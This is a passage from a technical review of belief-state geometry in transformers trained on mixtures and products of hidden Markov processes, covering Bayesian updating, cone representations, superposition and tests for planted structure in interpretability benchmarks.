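A component's weight after a sequence is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to the whole sequence. We can therefore compute the answer key by running one small update per component and keeping a running product of the probabilities $r_c$. Ray and colleagues add that the construction also works for generalized HMMs, so a Bloch Walk process could be a component.

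### Two coins

A coin has one hidden state, so the belief about that state is always 1 and only the weights change. For the coins with biases 0.7 and 0.3, the matrices are

$$T^{(H)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(T)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0\\0&0.7\end{pmatrix},$$

and with equal priors the starting vector is $(0.5,0.5)$. After heads, heads, tails, the coin with bias 0.7 has likelihood $0.7\times0.7\times0.3=0.147$ and the other has $0.3\times0.3\times0.7=0.063$. The posterior probability of the first coin is $0.147/0.210=0.7$, and the probability of heads on the next flip is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$.

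After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the posterior is

$$w_1=\frac{0.7^h\,0.3^t}{0.7^h\,0.3^t+0.3^h\,0.7^t}=\frac{1}{1+(3/7)^{h-t}}.$$

For this pair, the belief depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so heads, heads, tails gives the same belief as a single head. The belief geometry is a row of points on a segment that get closer together towards the ends.

A long sequence usually brings the belief close to certainty about the true source, but not always. If the source is the coin with bias 0.7, about 8% of eleven-flip sequences contain more tails than heads, and the correct posterior then gives the wrong coin the higher probability. A perfect network would represent that posterior. Activations from a mixture should therefore be compared with the posterior, because grouping them by the true source would put some correct activations in the wrong group.

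### Two Mess3 components

With components that have several hidden states, the observer must track both the source and the state within it. Take two Mess3 processes with equal priors. Component 1 has $\alpha=0.60$ and $x=0.15$, and component 2 has $\alpha=0.79$ and $x=0.11$. Component 2 therefore gives clearer evidence about its state and stays in the same state for longer. Both emit the tokens 0, 1 and 2. The matrix for token 0, rounded to three decimals, is

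$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.420&0.030&0.030&0&0&0\\0.090&0.140&0.030&0&0&0\\0.090&0.030&0.140&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0.616&0.012&0.012\\0&0&0&0.087&0.082&0.012\\0&0&0&0.087&0.012&0.082\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first token gives no evidence about the source, because each component emits all three tokens equally often. If the first token is a 0, the weights stay at one half, but the beliefs within the components become $(0.60,0.20,0.20)$ and $(0.79,0.105,0.105)$.

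If the second token is also 0, the components differ. Applying the upper block to $(0.60,0.20,0.20)$ gives $(0.288,0.052,0.052)$, which sums to 0.392. Applying the lower block to the other belief gives about $(0.505,0.019,0.019)$, which sums to 0.543. These sums are the probabilities that the components gave to a second 0. The posterior weights are

$$w_1=\frac{0.392}{0.392+0.543}\approx0.42,\qquad w_2\approx0.58.$$

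Dividing all six numbers by $0.935$, the sum of the two probabilities, gives the belief $(0.308,0.056,0.056,0.540,0.020,0.020)$. A repeated token favours component 2 because its states last longer and its tokens follow them more closely. A change of token favours component 1:

| Context | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Belief within component 1 | Belief within component 2 | Six-entry belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
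| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.167, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167) |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.790, 0.105, 0.105) | (0.300, 0.100, 0.100, 0.395, 0.053, 0.053) |
| 0, 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) | (0.930, 0.035, 0.035) | (0.308, 0.056, 0.056, 0.540, 0.020, 0.020) |
| 0, 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) | (0.294, 0.623, 0.083) | (0.180, 0.293, 0.098, 0.126, 0.268, 0.036) |
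| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | (0.815, 0.093, 0.093) | (0.958, 0.021, 0.021) | (0.162, 0.018, 0.018, 0.767, 0.017, 0.017) |

For the coins, the counts are enough to infer the source, but here the order of the tokens also matters. A sequence with long runs and one that switches often can contain the same number of each token and still be evidence for different components.

### Two cones in five dimensions

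The six entries sum to 1, so the beliefs lie in a five-dimensional space. The first three entries are $w_1\eta_1$, a point in the triangle of component 1 scaled by $w_1$. The triangle has its full size when $w_1$ is 1 and shrinks towards the origin as $w_1$ falls. Together, the triangles of all sizes form a pyramid with its tip at the origin. Ray and colleagues call this pyramid a cone. The last three entries form another cone in the same way.

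The cones are two views of the same points, so each context gives one point in each cone. Because the weights sum to 1, a context near the base of one cone is near the tip of the other. In the full space, every belief lies on a straight line between a point in the triangle of component 1 and a point in the triangle of component 2. Two of the five dimensions come from each triangle, and the fifth is the position along the line.

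As evidence accumulates, most beliefs move towards one of the two triangles, so the geometry for a single long sequence collapses to the two dimensions of the active component. Beliefs from all sequences together still span five dimensions, because different sequences collapse onto different triangles. Any count of dimensions therefore depends on which contexts it includes.

In a product, nothing collapses. The same two Mess3 processes give quite different objects when they run as factors:

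| | Two Mess3 factors (product) | Two Mess3 components (mixture) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | tensor product, 9 × 9 matrices | direct sum, 6 × 6 matrices |
| Tokens | 9 | 3 |
| Dimensions of the beliefs | 8 joint or 4 factored | 5 |
| Late in a long sequence | both beliefs matter for prediction | usually only one matters |

The components' beliefs also vary together because they are all updated on the same tokens, whereas independent factors emit separate sub-tokens and so have statistically independent beliefs. In the table of contexts, for example, both components' beliefs favour the first state after 0, 0 and the second state after 0, 1. A discovery method that looks for independent parts may therefore have trouble separating the two triangles.

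The components also need different parameters, because two identical components of a mixture are indistinguishable. Their beliefs would always match, their weights would stay at the prior, and one triangle would hold everything a predictor needs, leaving no second component to discover. In a product, three identical Mess3 factors would still be three separate parts.

Ray and colleagues also note that predicting the next token alone requires fewer than the five dimensions. A next-token forecast over a three-token vocabulary varies in only two dimensions, so contexts with nearly the same forecast can lie far apart in the belief geometry. In the five-factor product of Shai and colleagues, however, the next-token forecast determined the beliefs. A mixture therefore tests both whether the network keeps information about later tokens and how it arranges that information.

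### How quickly the source becomes clear

For the Mess3 pair, the evidence builds slowly. When component 2 is active, the second token raises the natural log odds in its favour by about 0.046 on average, and the third by about 0.048. Odds of 99 to 1 are log odds of 4.6, so reaching them at this pace would take about a hundred tokens. In sequences of eight tokens, the length Shai and colleagues use in their main product experiments, the average evidence would bring the odds to only about 1.4 to 1. Sequences this short would show the middle of the cones but very little of the collapse.

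Some components separate faster than the Mess3 pair. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) build a toy text source with two components. "Mr." is always followed by "Wonka" in one and by "Dursley" in the other, so seeing either surname once reduces the other component's weight to zero. With the Mess3 pair, every token sequence is possible under both components, so neither weight ever reaches zero.

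Crutchfield describes a case between these extremes. One component never emits two 0s in a row and the other never emits two 1s in a row. Otherwise, each component's next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A repeated bit identifies the source immediately. While the bits alternate, every second token cancels the evidence from the one before. Starting from equal priors, the weight of the component without repeated 0s is $\tfrac13$ after 0, $\tfrac12$ after 01, $\tfrac13$ after 010 and $\tfrac12$ again after 0101. Perfect alternation would never reveal the source, but the probability of unbroken alternation shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

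This mixture has only nine distinct beliefs. Four occur when the observer knows both the source and the state, and the other five occur only while the source is uncertain. Other mixtures can have infinitely many, even when each component has only one. For example, Crutchfield also mixes a source that emits only 1s with a fair coin, each of which has a single hidden state. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the constant source after $k$ ones is $2^k/(2^k+1)$, which takes a new value at every step. (Crutchfield gives $\tfrac34$ after the first 1, but this formula gives $\tfrac23$.)

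### Another encoding of the same beliefs

The cones are a natural way to store the beliefs, but a network could instead store the belief within each component unscaled and keep the weights separately. For the context 0, 0, it would store $(0.735,0.133,0.133)$, $(0.930,0.035,0.035)$ and the weight 0.42. The cones store the same two beliefs multiplied by 0.42 and 0.58.

Ray and colleagues concede in a footnote that this alternative carries the same information in the same number of dimensions. For components with $d_1,\dots,d_K$ hidden states, it needs $d_c-1$ dimensions for each belief and $K-1$ for the weights. The total is

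$$\sum_{c=1}^{K}(d_c-1)+(K-1)=\sum_{c=1}^{K}d_c-1,$$

which is also the dimension of the direct sum. For two Mess3 components, both encodings need five.

They derive the cones by assuming that the update is linear apart from the rescaling and that the probability of each token is a linear function of the stored vector. With the cones, the probability of token $x$ is $\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf1$, a weighted sum of the six entries of $\eta$. With the alternative, a network would first have to multiply the stored beliefs by the stored weights.

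Results from product processes give reason to doubt that trained networks satisfy the assumption about token probabilities. In a product, a token's probability is linear in the joint belief but not in the factored beliefs, because computing it requires multiplying the factors' separate probabilities. Shai and colleagues nevertheless found that transformers learn the factored form. If networks don't need a linear readout for products, they might not need one for mixtures either.

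The term "ground truth" should therefore cover only part of the prediction. The process and the context determine the weights and the beliefs within each component, so these values are the same for every optimal predictor. The cones add a hypothesis about how a network arranges those values. A blind method that returned two full-size triangles and a separate segment for the weight would have found the planted components, but it would score poorly when compared with the cones.

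The two encodings are not linear transformations of each other, so an experiment can distinguish them. One could fit one linear map to the weighted beliefs $w_c\eta_c$ and another to the full-size beliefs and weights, then compare their errors on held-out contexts. A more direct test is to measure how much the activations vary within a component's subspace in contexts where that component has become very unlikely. They should barely vary under the cone hypothesis, but vary as much as before under the alternative. Ray and colleagues trained a transformer on two Mess3 components and found that it fits the cones closely, but they report no corresponding figure for the alternative.

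A network could also store the logarithm of the odds instead of the weight itself. For the two coins, each head adds about 0.85 to that logarithm and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the network could easily compute it by adding up contributions from earlier tokens. Because the logarithm is a curved function of the weight, a straight-line fit to the weight would show systematic errors near the two ends.

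### How the prediction loss falls

Uncertainty about the source also affects how well a network can predict. The usual measure is the loss at each position, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. In a mixture, the loss of an optimal predictor falls as the context reveals the source. It approaches the average loss of predictors that are given the source from the start, with each component weighted by its prior.

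For the two coins, the loss on the first flip is 0.693 with natural logarithms, and it approaches 0.611 with more flips. The excess over this limit falls from 0.082 at the start to about 0.022 after ten flips. A bound that Crutchfield gives for the entropy of a mixture implies that the total excess over the whole sequence is at most the uncertainty in the original draw, which is $\ln 2\approx0.693$ for two equally likely components. Source uncertainty therefore adds very little to the average loss per token in long sequences.

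Riechers and colleagues use this fall in loss to explain in-context learning, a network's ability to improve at a task during a sequence without changes to its weights. To predict a non-ergodic source well, a network has to identify the active component from the context, so it must learn in context. They trained transformers on sequences from bags of $N$ coins with evenly spaced biases, $1/(N+1)$, $2/(N+1)$ and so on. The measured losses followed the calculated curves, but they matched at the first few positions only when each sequence started with a special marker.

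The loss on one component also depends on which other components are in the bag. With three coins of bias $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac34$, a network tested on the fair coin starts with the correct forecast of one half. After one head, the posterior probabilities of the three coins are $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac12$, and the forecast for heads rises to 0.583. The expected loss on the fair coin increases from 0.693 to 0.707 before eventually returning to 0.693. This temporary rise is correct for a predictor that must infer the coin from its flips.

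The speed of the decline depends on the number of components. With only a few coins, the excess loss eventually shrinks exponentially. As the number of coins grows, the decline approaches a power law. In the limit of infinitely many coins with evenly spread biases, Riechers and colleagues show that the excess after $n$ flips is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}$$

for large $n$. It is about 0.005 after a hundred flips, and doubling the length of the context halves it. There is always another coin with a slightly different bias to rule out, and distinguishing it takes ever more flips. The excess added up over the sequence now grows without limit, roughly as half the logarithm of its length.

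Slow decline is therefore a sign of many similar components, and a mixture of two or three will not produce it. But it does not prove that the source is a mixture, because Riechers and colleagues point out that ergodic sources with nested grammatical structure, such as matching parentheses, can also produce a power law.

### A continuum of coins

The belief geometry also changes in the limit of infinitely many coins. The direct sum would need a separate block for every possible bias, and the cone picture would have infinitely many cones. The sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule becomes an integral.

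The observer needs to remember far less than this suggests. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is

$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

After heads, heads, tails, this gives $\tfrac35$. The counts of heads and tails determine the full posterior over biases, and therefore every prediction about later flips. Ray and colleagues parameterize the resulting geometry by the share of heads, which estimates the bias, and the total number of flips, which shows how certain that estimate is.

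Two parameters are also enough for a large but finite bag. With 99 coins, the belief is a list of 99 probabilities and has 98 dimensions, but the two counts determine it completely. The possible beliefs therefore form a curved, two-parameter family of points in that space. A linear method may need many directions to describe this family, while a method that allows for curvature could find that it has only two parameters. Ray and colleagues leave open whether a network would store the posterior or keep running counts. Until an experiment settles this, a continuum of sources provides a poor ground truth for testing methods that look for separate flat subspaces.

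The counts are sufficient because a given coin's flips are independent. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies a different kind of mixture, where a new random draw at every step decides which earlier token will influence the next one. Only the probabilities of these draws stay the same throughout a sequence. They can take a continuous range of values, so there is again a continuum of possible sources, but here the exact average over the posterior has no closed form.

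### Mixtures of products

Each component of a mixture may itself be a product of several factors. Each sequence then comes from one of several groups of processes, and the processes within a group run side by side. An observer must infer which group is active and track a belief for every factor in each group.

Suppose that there are $K$ components and that each is a product of $N$ independent three-state factors. The direct sum has $K\,3^N$ hidden states, so its joint beliefs need $K\,3^N-1$ dimensions. In a weighted factored form, each component needs two dimensions for each of its factors, scaled by the component's weight, and one more for the weight itself. The weights sum to 1, which removes one dimension from the total:

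$$D=K(2N+1)-1.$$

For two components with five factors each, the formula gives 21 dimensions, compared with 485 for the joint beliefs. For $N=1$ and $K=2$, it gives the five dimensions of the Mess3 pair. Storing full-size factor beliefs and separate weights would require the same number of dimensions. The formula is arithmetic, not a tested result. Ray and colleagues predict that networks trained on such data would factor each component while also tracking the weights, but they do not report an experiment testing this.

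The count also assumes that the components have no factors in common. Suppose that two components each consist of two Mess3 factors, and that one of these factors is identical in both, with the same sub-tokens. The direct sum then simplifies:

$$(F\otimes G_1)\oplus(F\otimes G_2)=F\otimes(G_1\oplus G_2).$$

Here $F$ stands for the matrices of the shared factor, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ for those of the factors that differ. The right-hand side is a product of $F$ with an ordinary two-component mixture. It needs only $2+5=7$ dimensions, while the formula gives nine. A blind method that returned one shared triangle and two cones would be correct, even if the builder had planted two separate products. To get a single clear answer, the builder therefore needs to choose components without shared factors or simplify the planted decomposition before scoring.

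Mixtures also avoid the growth in vocabulary that limits products. Their components can share tokens, so a mixture of a hundred different Mess3 processes needs only three tokens. Its beliefs could have up to 299 dimensions, which is more than the number of orthogonal directions in a small transformer's residual stream.

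## Putting more processes into a network than it has dimensions for

The transformers described so far had more dimensions than they needed. The five factors of Shai and colleagues need ten dimensions in factored form, and the networks had residual streams of 120 and 480 dimensions. The two-component mixture of Ray and colleagues needs five. Each factor or component could therefore have its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. A language model probably represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so a discovery method that works only on orthogonal subspaces may fail there. A benchmark can test for this failure by including processes that together need more dimensions than the network has.

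### Features that share a dimension

Superposition was not a new idea in 2022, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it a simple experimental form. A feature in their sense is a number that describes the input, such as whether a text mentions a dog, and it may be zero on most inputs. Their toy network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter hidden vector $h$ and then tries to restore the list:

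$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. In an example with five features and two dimensions, how the network stored the features depended on how often they were present. When they were common, the two most important features took one dimension each, and the network did not store the other three. When they were rarer, four features shared the two dimensions as pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they were rarer still, all five were stored, arranged as a pentagon.

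The smallest case has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, in one dimension, with $h=f_1-f_2$. If $f_1=0.8$ and $f_2=0$, the readouts $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)=0.8$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)=0$ are both correct. If $f_1=0.8$ and $f_2=0.5$, the readouts are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. This error is called interference. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on only one input in 400.

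*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where the readout of an absent feature picks up a present one, from simultaneous interference, where two present features distort each other. In toy models, features that seldom occur together share directions more often than features that frequently do. Features that never occur together are the best candidates for sharing.

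How well superposed features can be recovered also depends on the readout. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that with two sparse features in one dimension, the best linear readout reaches an $R^2$ of only $\tfrac12$ for each. The ReLU readout's $R^2$ approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The usual test for belief geometries is a linear regression, so this affects them directly.

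### From directions to subspaces

A belief geometry needs more than one direction. The triangle of a Mess3 component spans a plane, and the cone it forms as the component's posterior weight changes spans three dimensions. When belief geometries are in superposition, several such subspaces overlap.

A toy experiment in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) suggests which subspaces would overlap. A network represented 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features were split into two groups of 20, and those within each group were mutually exclusive. The trained network placed the two groups in perpendicular subspaces, so only features in the same group overlapped. By analogy, the independent factors of a product should stay perpendicular, while the components of a mixture should share space because they are mutually exclusive. The analogy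 is imperfect because each feature in the experiment was a single direction.

To measure the overlap of two $k$-dimensional subspaces $A$ and $B$, let $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning them. Then

$$\mathrm{overlap}(A,B)=\frac1k\,\big\|Q_A^{\top}Q_B\big\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squares of all the entries. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For two random subspaces in $d$ dimensions, it is $k/d$ on average, because a random $k$-dimensional subspace contains on average a share $k/d$ of any vector's squared length. Two random planes in 128 dimensions therefore overlap by about 0.016, and two random three-dimensional subspaces by about 0.023.

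These values are a baseline for judging any claim that two recovered parts share directions, including claims about the five-factor process. But the right $d$ is the number of dimensions the activations actually occupy. If they occupy only ten of the 128, two random planes within those ten overlap by 0.2.

### When a benchmark forces an overlap

A mixture of $M$ Mess3 components has $3M$ hidden states, so its beliefs need $3M-1$ dimensions, and 43 components exactly fill a residual stream of width 128. A product of $N$ three-state factors needs only $2N$ dimensions in factored form, so 65 factors are needed to exceed the same width. If every combination of sub-tokens has its own token, 65 factors require a vocabulary of $3^{65}$, or about $10^{31}$, tokens.

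| Width of the residual stream | Mess3 components needed to exceed it | Tokens in the mixture | Mess3 factors needed to exceed it | Tokens in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12 | 3 | 17 | about 130 million |
| 64 | 22 | 3 | 33 | about 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 128 | 44 | 3 | 65 | about 10³¹ |

Mixtures are the practical way to build a test of superposition. One could instead shrink the network, since a stream of width eight is too narrow for the ten dimensions of the five-factor process, which has only 432 tokens. But all five beliefs matter at every position, so any overlap between them would cause interference at every position. The toy models suggest that the network would then drop or blur some of the beliefs.

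The count $3M-1$ includes directions in which the beliefs hardly vary, so a mixture can exceed the network's width without being a hard test. A linear map from a 128-dimensional vector produces points in a flat space of at most 128 dimensions, and no such space captures more of the beliefs' variance than their first 128 principal components. The $R^2$ of the regression, pooled over all belief entries, is therefore at most the cumulative explained variance $\mathrm{CEV}(128)$ of the true beliefs, however the activations are arranged. A benchmark designer can calculate this ceiling before training. If it is 0.999, the mixture barely tests superposition, even with a hundred components.

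The overlap between individual pairs can also be small. For $M$ subspaces of dimension $k$ with $Mk>d$, the average overlap over all pairs is at least

$$\frac{Mk-d}{d\,(M-1)}.$$

For a hundred cones in 128 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.014, below the chance value of 0.023. The average overlap can therefore be below chance even when the cones are severely crowded.

The average can also fail to show how the overlap is distributed. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that, across 3,200 training runs of the toy model, the networks used nearly all their hidden dimensions and the features separated into groups, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others. In such an arrangement, most pairs of features do not overlap at all and a few overlap strongly.

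A crowded network may not represent every component. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase of the toy model, in which some features overlap while others have directions of almost zero length, and a full phase in which all features are present. A network trained on a large mixture might similarly leave out some components, so experimenters need to check which ones it represents before counting missed components as failures of a discovery method.

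### Interference early and late in a sequence

Interference in a mixture depends on how the observer's belief is spread over the components. Suppose that each component's contribution to the activation has a length proportional to its posterior weight $w_c$ and lies in a random $k$-dimensional subspace. Projecting the activation onto the subspace of component $c$ also picks up a share $k/d$ of the squared length of every other contribution. If these errors add up like independent noise, their size relative to the signal is roughly

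$$\frac{k}{d}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j\neq c}w_j^2}{w_c^2}.$$

For a hundred cones in 128 dimensions, this gives:

| Posterior weights | Squared interference relative to squared signal |
|---|---|
| 100 components with 1% each | 2.3 |
| 10 components with 10% each | 0.21 |
| 2 components with 50% each | 0.023 |
| 1 component with 98%, the rest spread evenly | less than 0.000001 |

The interference is larger than the signal at the start of a sequence but hardly affects the active component by late in the sequence, which is why mixtures suit superposition. Ray and colleagues describe the features of a mixture as "eventually sparse" for the same reason. The active component still leaks into the readouts of the others, where it produces a false signal with about 15% of its own length. A nonlinear readout could remove this signal with a threshold, but a linear probe would show faint cones for components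 that the context has ruled out.

Late positions may lie beyond the end of the training sequences. Ray and colleagues use sequences of 127 tokens after the start marker. With 99 coins whose biases are 0.01 apart, 127 flips of the fair coin determine its bias only to within about 0.044, so the posterior is still spread over the equivalent of about 16 equally likely coins. A benchmark therefore needs components that differ enough to be distinguished within the context.

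A transformer may also not store every belief early on, because forecasting the next token does not require the full belief, and attention can reread earlier tokens when they become relevant. A LessWrong post, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, describes an informal test with hidden coins that mattered for prediction only at first. Narrowing the residual stream did not by itself remove the information about an irrelevant coin, probably because attention could recover it from the context. With many coins, narrower networks lost information about the oldest ones first. The post gives no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a network short of space may drop beliefs as well as overlap them.

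### Three causes of apparent overlap

Two triangles that appear on top of each other in a plot may be in superposition, but there are two other explanations.

PCA can mix subspaces that are at right angles. Suppose that a network stores two quantities along perpendicular directions, with variance 1 each and a positive correlation $\rho$. Their covariance matrix and its leading direction are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\\rho&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(1,1).$$

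The first principal component therefore contains both quantities in equal parts, although the network represents them separately. PCA cannot separate them even if $\rho=0$, because their variances are equal. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about individual neurons, which can respond to several features just because perpendicular feature directions do not line up with the neurons.

Components can also share structure because their dynamics are similar. After one token, the beliefs for the two Mess3 components from the previous section have moved away from the centre of the triangle in exactly the same direction, one 1.7 times as far as the other. After two tokens, their directions differ by at most about two degrees. A network could use this overlap to save dimensions by storing most of both beliefs in one plane. A discovery method that returned a single plane would then have found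 real structure.

| Cause | Arrangement in the network | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Distinct beliefs in overlapping subspaces | The overlap shrinks in a wider network trained on the same mixture |
| Mixing by PCA | Distinct beliefs in perpendicular subspaces | Subspaces fitted to each component separately are perpendicular |
| Shared dynamics | One subspace for what the beliefs have in common | The overlap remains in a wider network but shrinks with less similar components |

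When beliefs about different components are strongly correlated, the subspace that regression fits for one component can contain directions that store another. The fit should therefore include many contexts in which the beliefs differ.

Shared dynamics are a serious problem for large Mess3 mixtures. The family has only two parameters, so a hundred members must include many near-duplicates. Relabelling the tokens does not help, because the three states of Mess3 are interchangeable and relabelling gives the same process. Randomly chosen HMMs with three states and three tokens would be more varied, since each has up to 24 free probabilities, and a mixture of $M$ of them would still have $3M-1$ dimensions.

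### Experiments with many processes in one network

The closest experiments use ordinary Markov chains, in which the token is the state. The observer always knows the state, so the belief contains only the posterior weights of the chains, which need $K-1$ dimensions for $K$ chains.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on mixtures of 4 to 2,048 random ten-state chains, using sequences of 512 tokens. They found two broad strategies. A network can retrieve, by inferring which training chains fit the context and averaging their forecasts, or it can count the transitions in the context and forecast from those counts alone. Counting also works on chains outside the training set, but it involves no stored components for a discovery method to find.

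Counting became prominent at around 64 chains in networks of width 64 and at 1,024 chains in networks of width 256, so quadrupling the width raised the threshold sixteenfold. Park and colleagues attribute this to wider networks learning to retrieve more quickly, rather than to limited space. With two-state chains, which have only two parameters, counting almost never dominated, even with 2,048 chains. This is mildly encouraging for mixtures of simple processes, but 2,048 two-parameter chains lie so close together that retrieving and counting must often give similar forecasts.

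*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) separates learning speed from capacity, using similar chains and a width of 64. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to retrieve. With more, it first learned to count. The threshold depends on how quickly the network learns each mechanism. Slowing the learning of the counting mechanism roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of the active chain raised it about tenfold.

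Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, a network that has learned to count switches to retrieval if training continues long enough. Above the second, it keeps counting, which they attribute to a limit on what the network can represent.

In the retrieving networks, the second attention layer produces a vector that represents the posterior over chains. Transplanting this vector from one sequence into another made the forecasts follow the donor sequence's chain. If retrieval works for thousands of chains, a 64-dimensional stream can handle far more components than it has dimensions. This would not necessarily require thousands of separate features in superposition, because every chain's likelihood depends on the same table of 100 transition counts. The possible posteriors therefore form a curved family with at most about 100 parameters.

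*The Effect of Model Capacity on the Emergence of In-Context Learning* also reports that transformers with too little capacity stop using the best estimator for their training tasks and switch to one that suits unfamiliar tasks. A network trained on a mixture of more processes than it has dimensions for may therefore learn a general strategy instead of the overlapping cones the builder expected. With Mess3 components, it could estimate $\alpha$ and $x$ from the context and track a single belief under those estimates.

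Experiments with hidden states have not varied the width in this way. In *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 16-layer transformer of width 1,024 on a mixture of HMMs. They could identify the hidden state in earlier layers than the active HMM, but they did not compare the activations with the belief geometry. If the same order holds for Mess3 mixtures, the beliefs within components may appear in earlier layers than the weights that scale them into cones, and the choice of layer would affect what a discovery method finds.

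No published experiment appears to have tested belief geometries in a network too narrow to hold them at right angles, so the case for superposed cones rests on theory and on toy models with simpler features. A direct test could train networks of width 64, 128 and 256 on the same mixture of 60 random three-state HMMs. Keeping the components at right angles takes 179 dimensions, so only the widest network has room for all of them. Testing each network on sequences from HMMs outside the training set would show whether it retrieves the planted components or has learned a general strategy that doesn't contain them.

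## Training the network and checking that it holds the planted geometry

A blind method can only recover a geometry that the network has learned, so researchers need to test the network against the true belief states before running one. They check the prediction loss, then whether a linear map recovers the beliefs, then how many dimensions the activations occupy and how the parts are arranged within them.

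### Prediction loss

Shai and colleagues trained their main networks on eight-token sequences from the five-factor process. Each network was a transformer with four layers, three attention heads and a residual stream of width 120.

The builder of a process can calculate its lowest possible loss, but for this process the raw loss is easy to misread. Before the first token, all 432 tokens are equally likely, so the loss is $\ln 432\approx6.068$. After seeing one token, an optimal observer has an expected loss of about 5.979 on the next. A network that had not learned to use the context would therefore come within 1.5% of the optimum at this position.

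The factors also contribute unequally to the gap of 0.089 between no learning and optimal prediction. Each Bloch Walk accounts for 0.033 and each Mess3 factor for less than 0.008, so a network could fail to learn a whole Mess3 factor and still have a loss that looks nearly perfect. The excess loss should therefore be compared with this gap, and each factor needs its own test.

Longer training usually brings the network closer to the planted geometry, up to a point. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on a single Mess3 process for ten million steps. The excess loss and the error of the belief regression both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the regression error began to rise and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot express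 the exact beliefs, so training converges on a slightly different arrangement after passing closer to the exact one. The simple model behind this explanation does not fit the measured curve in detail. Still, the run shows that the last checkpoint may not be the closest match to the planted geometry.

### Regression onto each factor

Shai and colleagues tested for the beliefs by fitting one linear map from the residual stream after the last layer to all five belief vectors joined end to end. They left out the start marker because the starting belief of a Bloch Walk lies apart from all its later beliefs. Directions with very little variance can make the fit unstable, so they discarded those below a threshold, chosen by testing candidates on held-out data.

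The map recovered all five geometries, and its error fell along with the loss throughout training. The network therefore holds information about every factor, but this result does not show whether the representation is joint or factored, as explained in the section on products.

The shuffled-belief control described earlier guards against a map so flexible that it could fit any target. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses the same control and reports that $R^2$ behaved differently on sequences of only four tokens, where the beliefs are less varied. Scores should therefore come from contexts long enough for the beliefs to cover the geometry.

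### Counting dimensions

The factored representation of the five factors needs ten dimensions, while the true joint beliefs need 135 to capture 95% of their variance. The untrained network's activations needed about 100. This number dropped below ten early in training and then settled at 11. The loss fell quickly over roughly the first 1,000 steps, while the activations were losing dimensions, and more slowly afterwards.

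The number 11 fits the factored prediction well, but a network of width 120 cannot hold 135 dimensions, so it is a poor test of whether a network would learn the joint form. Shai and colleagues found stronger evidence in networks of width 480, which also stayed close to the factored prediction even though they could hold all 242 dimensions of the joint beliefs. Training on sequences of 33 or 101 tokens made no meaningful difference.

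The factoring begins at the token embedding, the table that gives each token its initial vector. After training, this table had about 12 singular values that were clearly above zero, which means that the token vectors spread out in about 12 directions. This is the number needed to record the sub-tokens. Three sub-tokens are the corners of a triangle, which takes two dimensions, and four are the corners of a tetrahedron, which takes three. The total for three Mess3 factors and two Bloch Walks is therefore

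$$3\times2+2\times3=12.$$

Plots of the trained embedding showed the 432 tokens grouped by sub-token. A different pair of directions separated the sub-tokens of each factor. The untrained embedding had no such pattern, so the network had learned during training which tokens share a sub-token.

### Varying one factor at a time

To find each factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues used a procedure they call vary-one analysis:

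1. Choose one factor, and fix the sub-token sequences of the other four.
2. Generate many sequences for the chosen factor, combine each with the four fixed sequences, and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of these activations, which removes the contribution of the fixed factors.
4. Repeat with many other choices of the fixed sequences, and pool the results.
5. Apply PCA to the pooled activations. The leading directions are the candidate subspace for the chosen factor.

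They then counted how many directions captured 95% of each factor's variance. The five counts added up to 14, but 12 directions were enough when they pooled the data from all five factors.

The comparison rests on a rule for the dimension of two subspaces combined:

$$\dim(A+B)=\dim A+\dim B-\dim(A\cap B).$$

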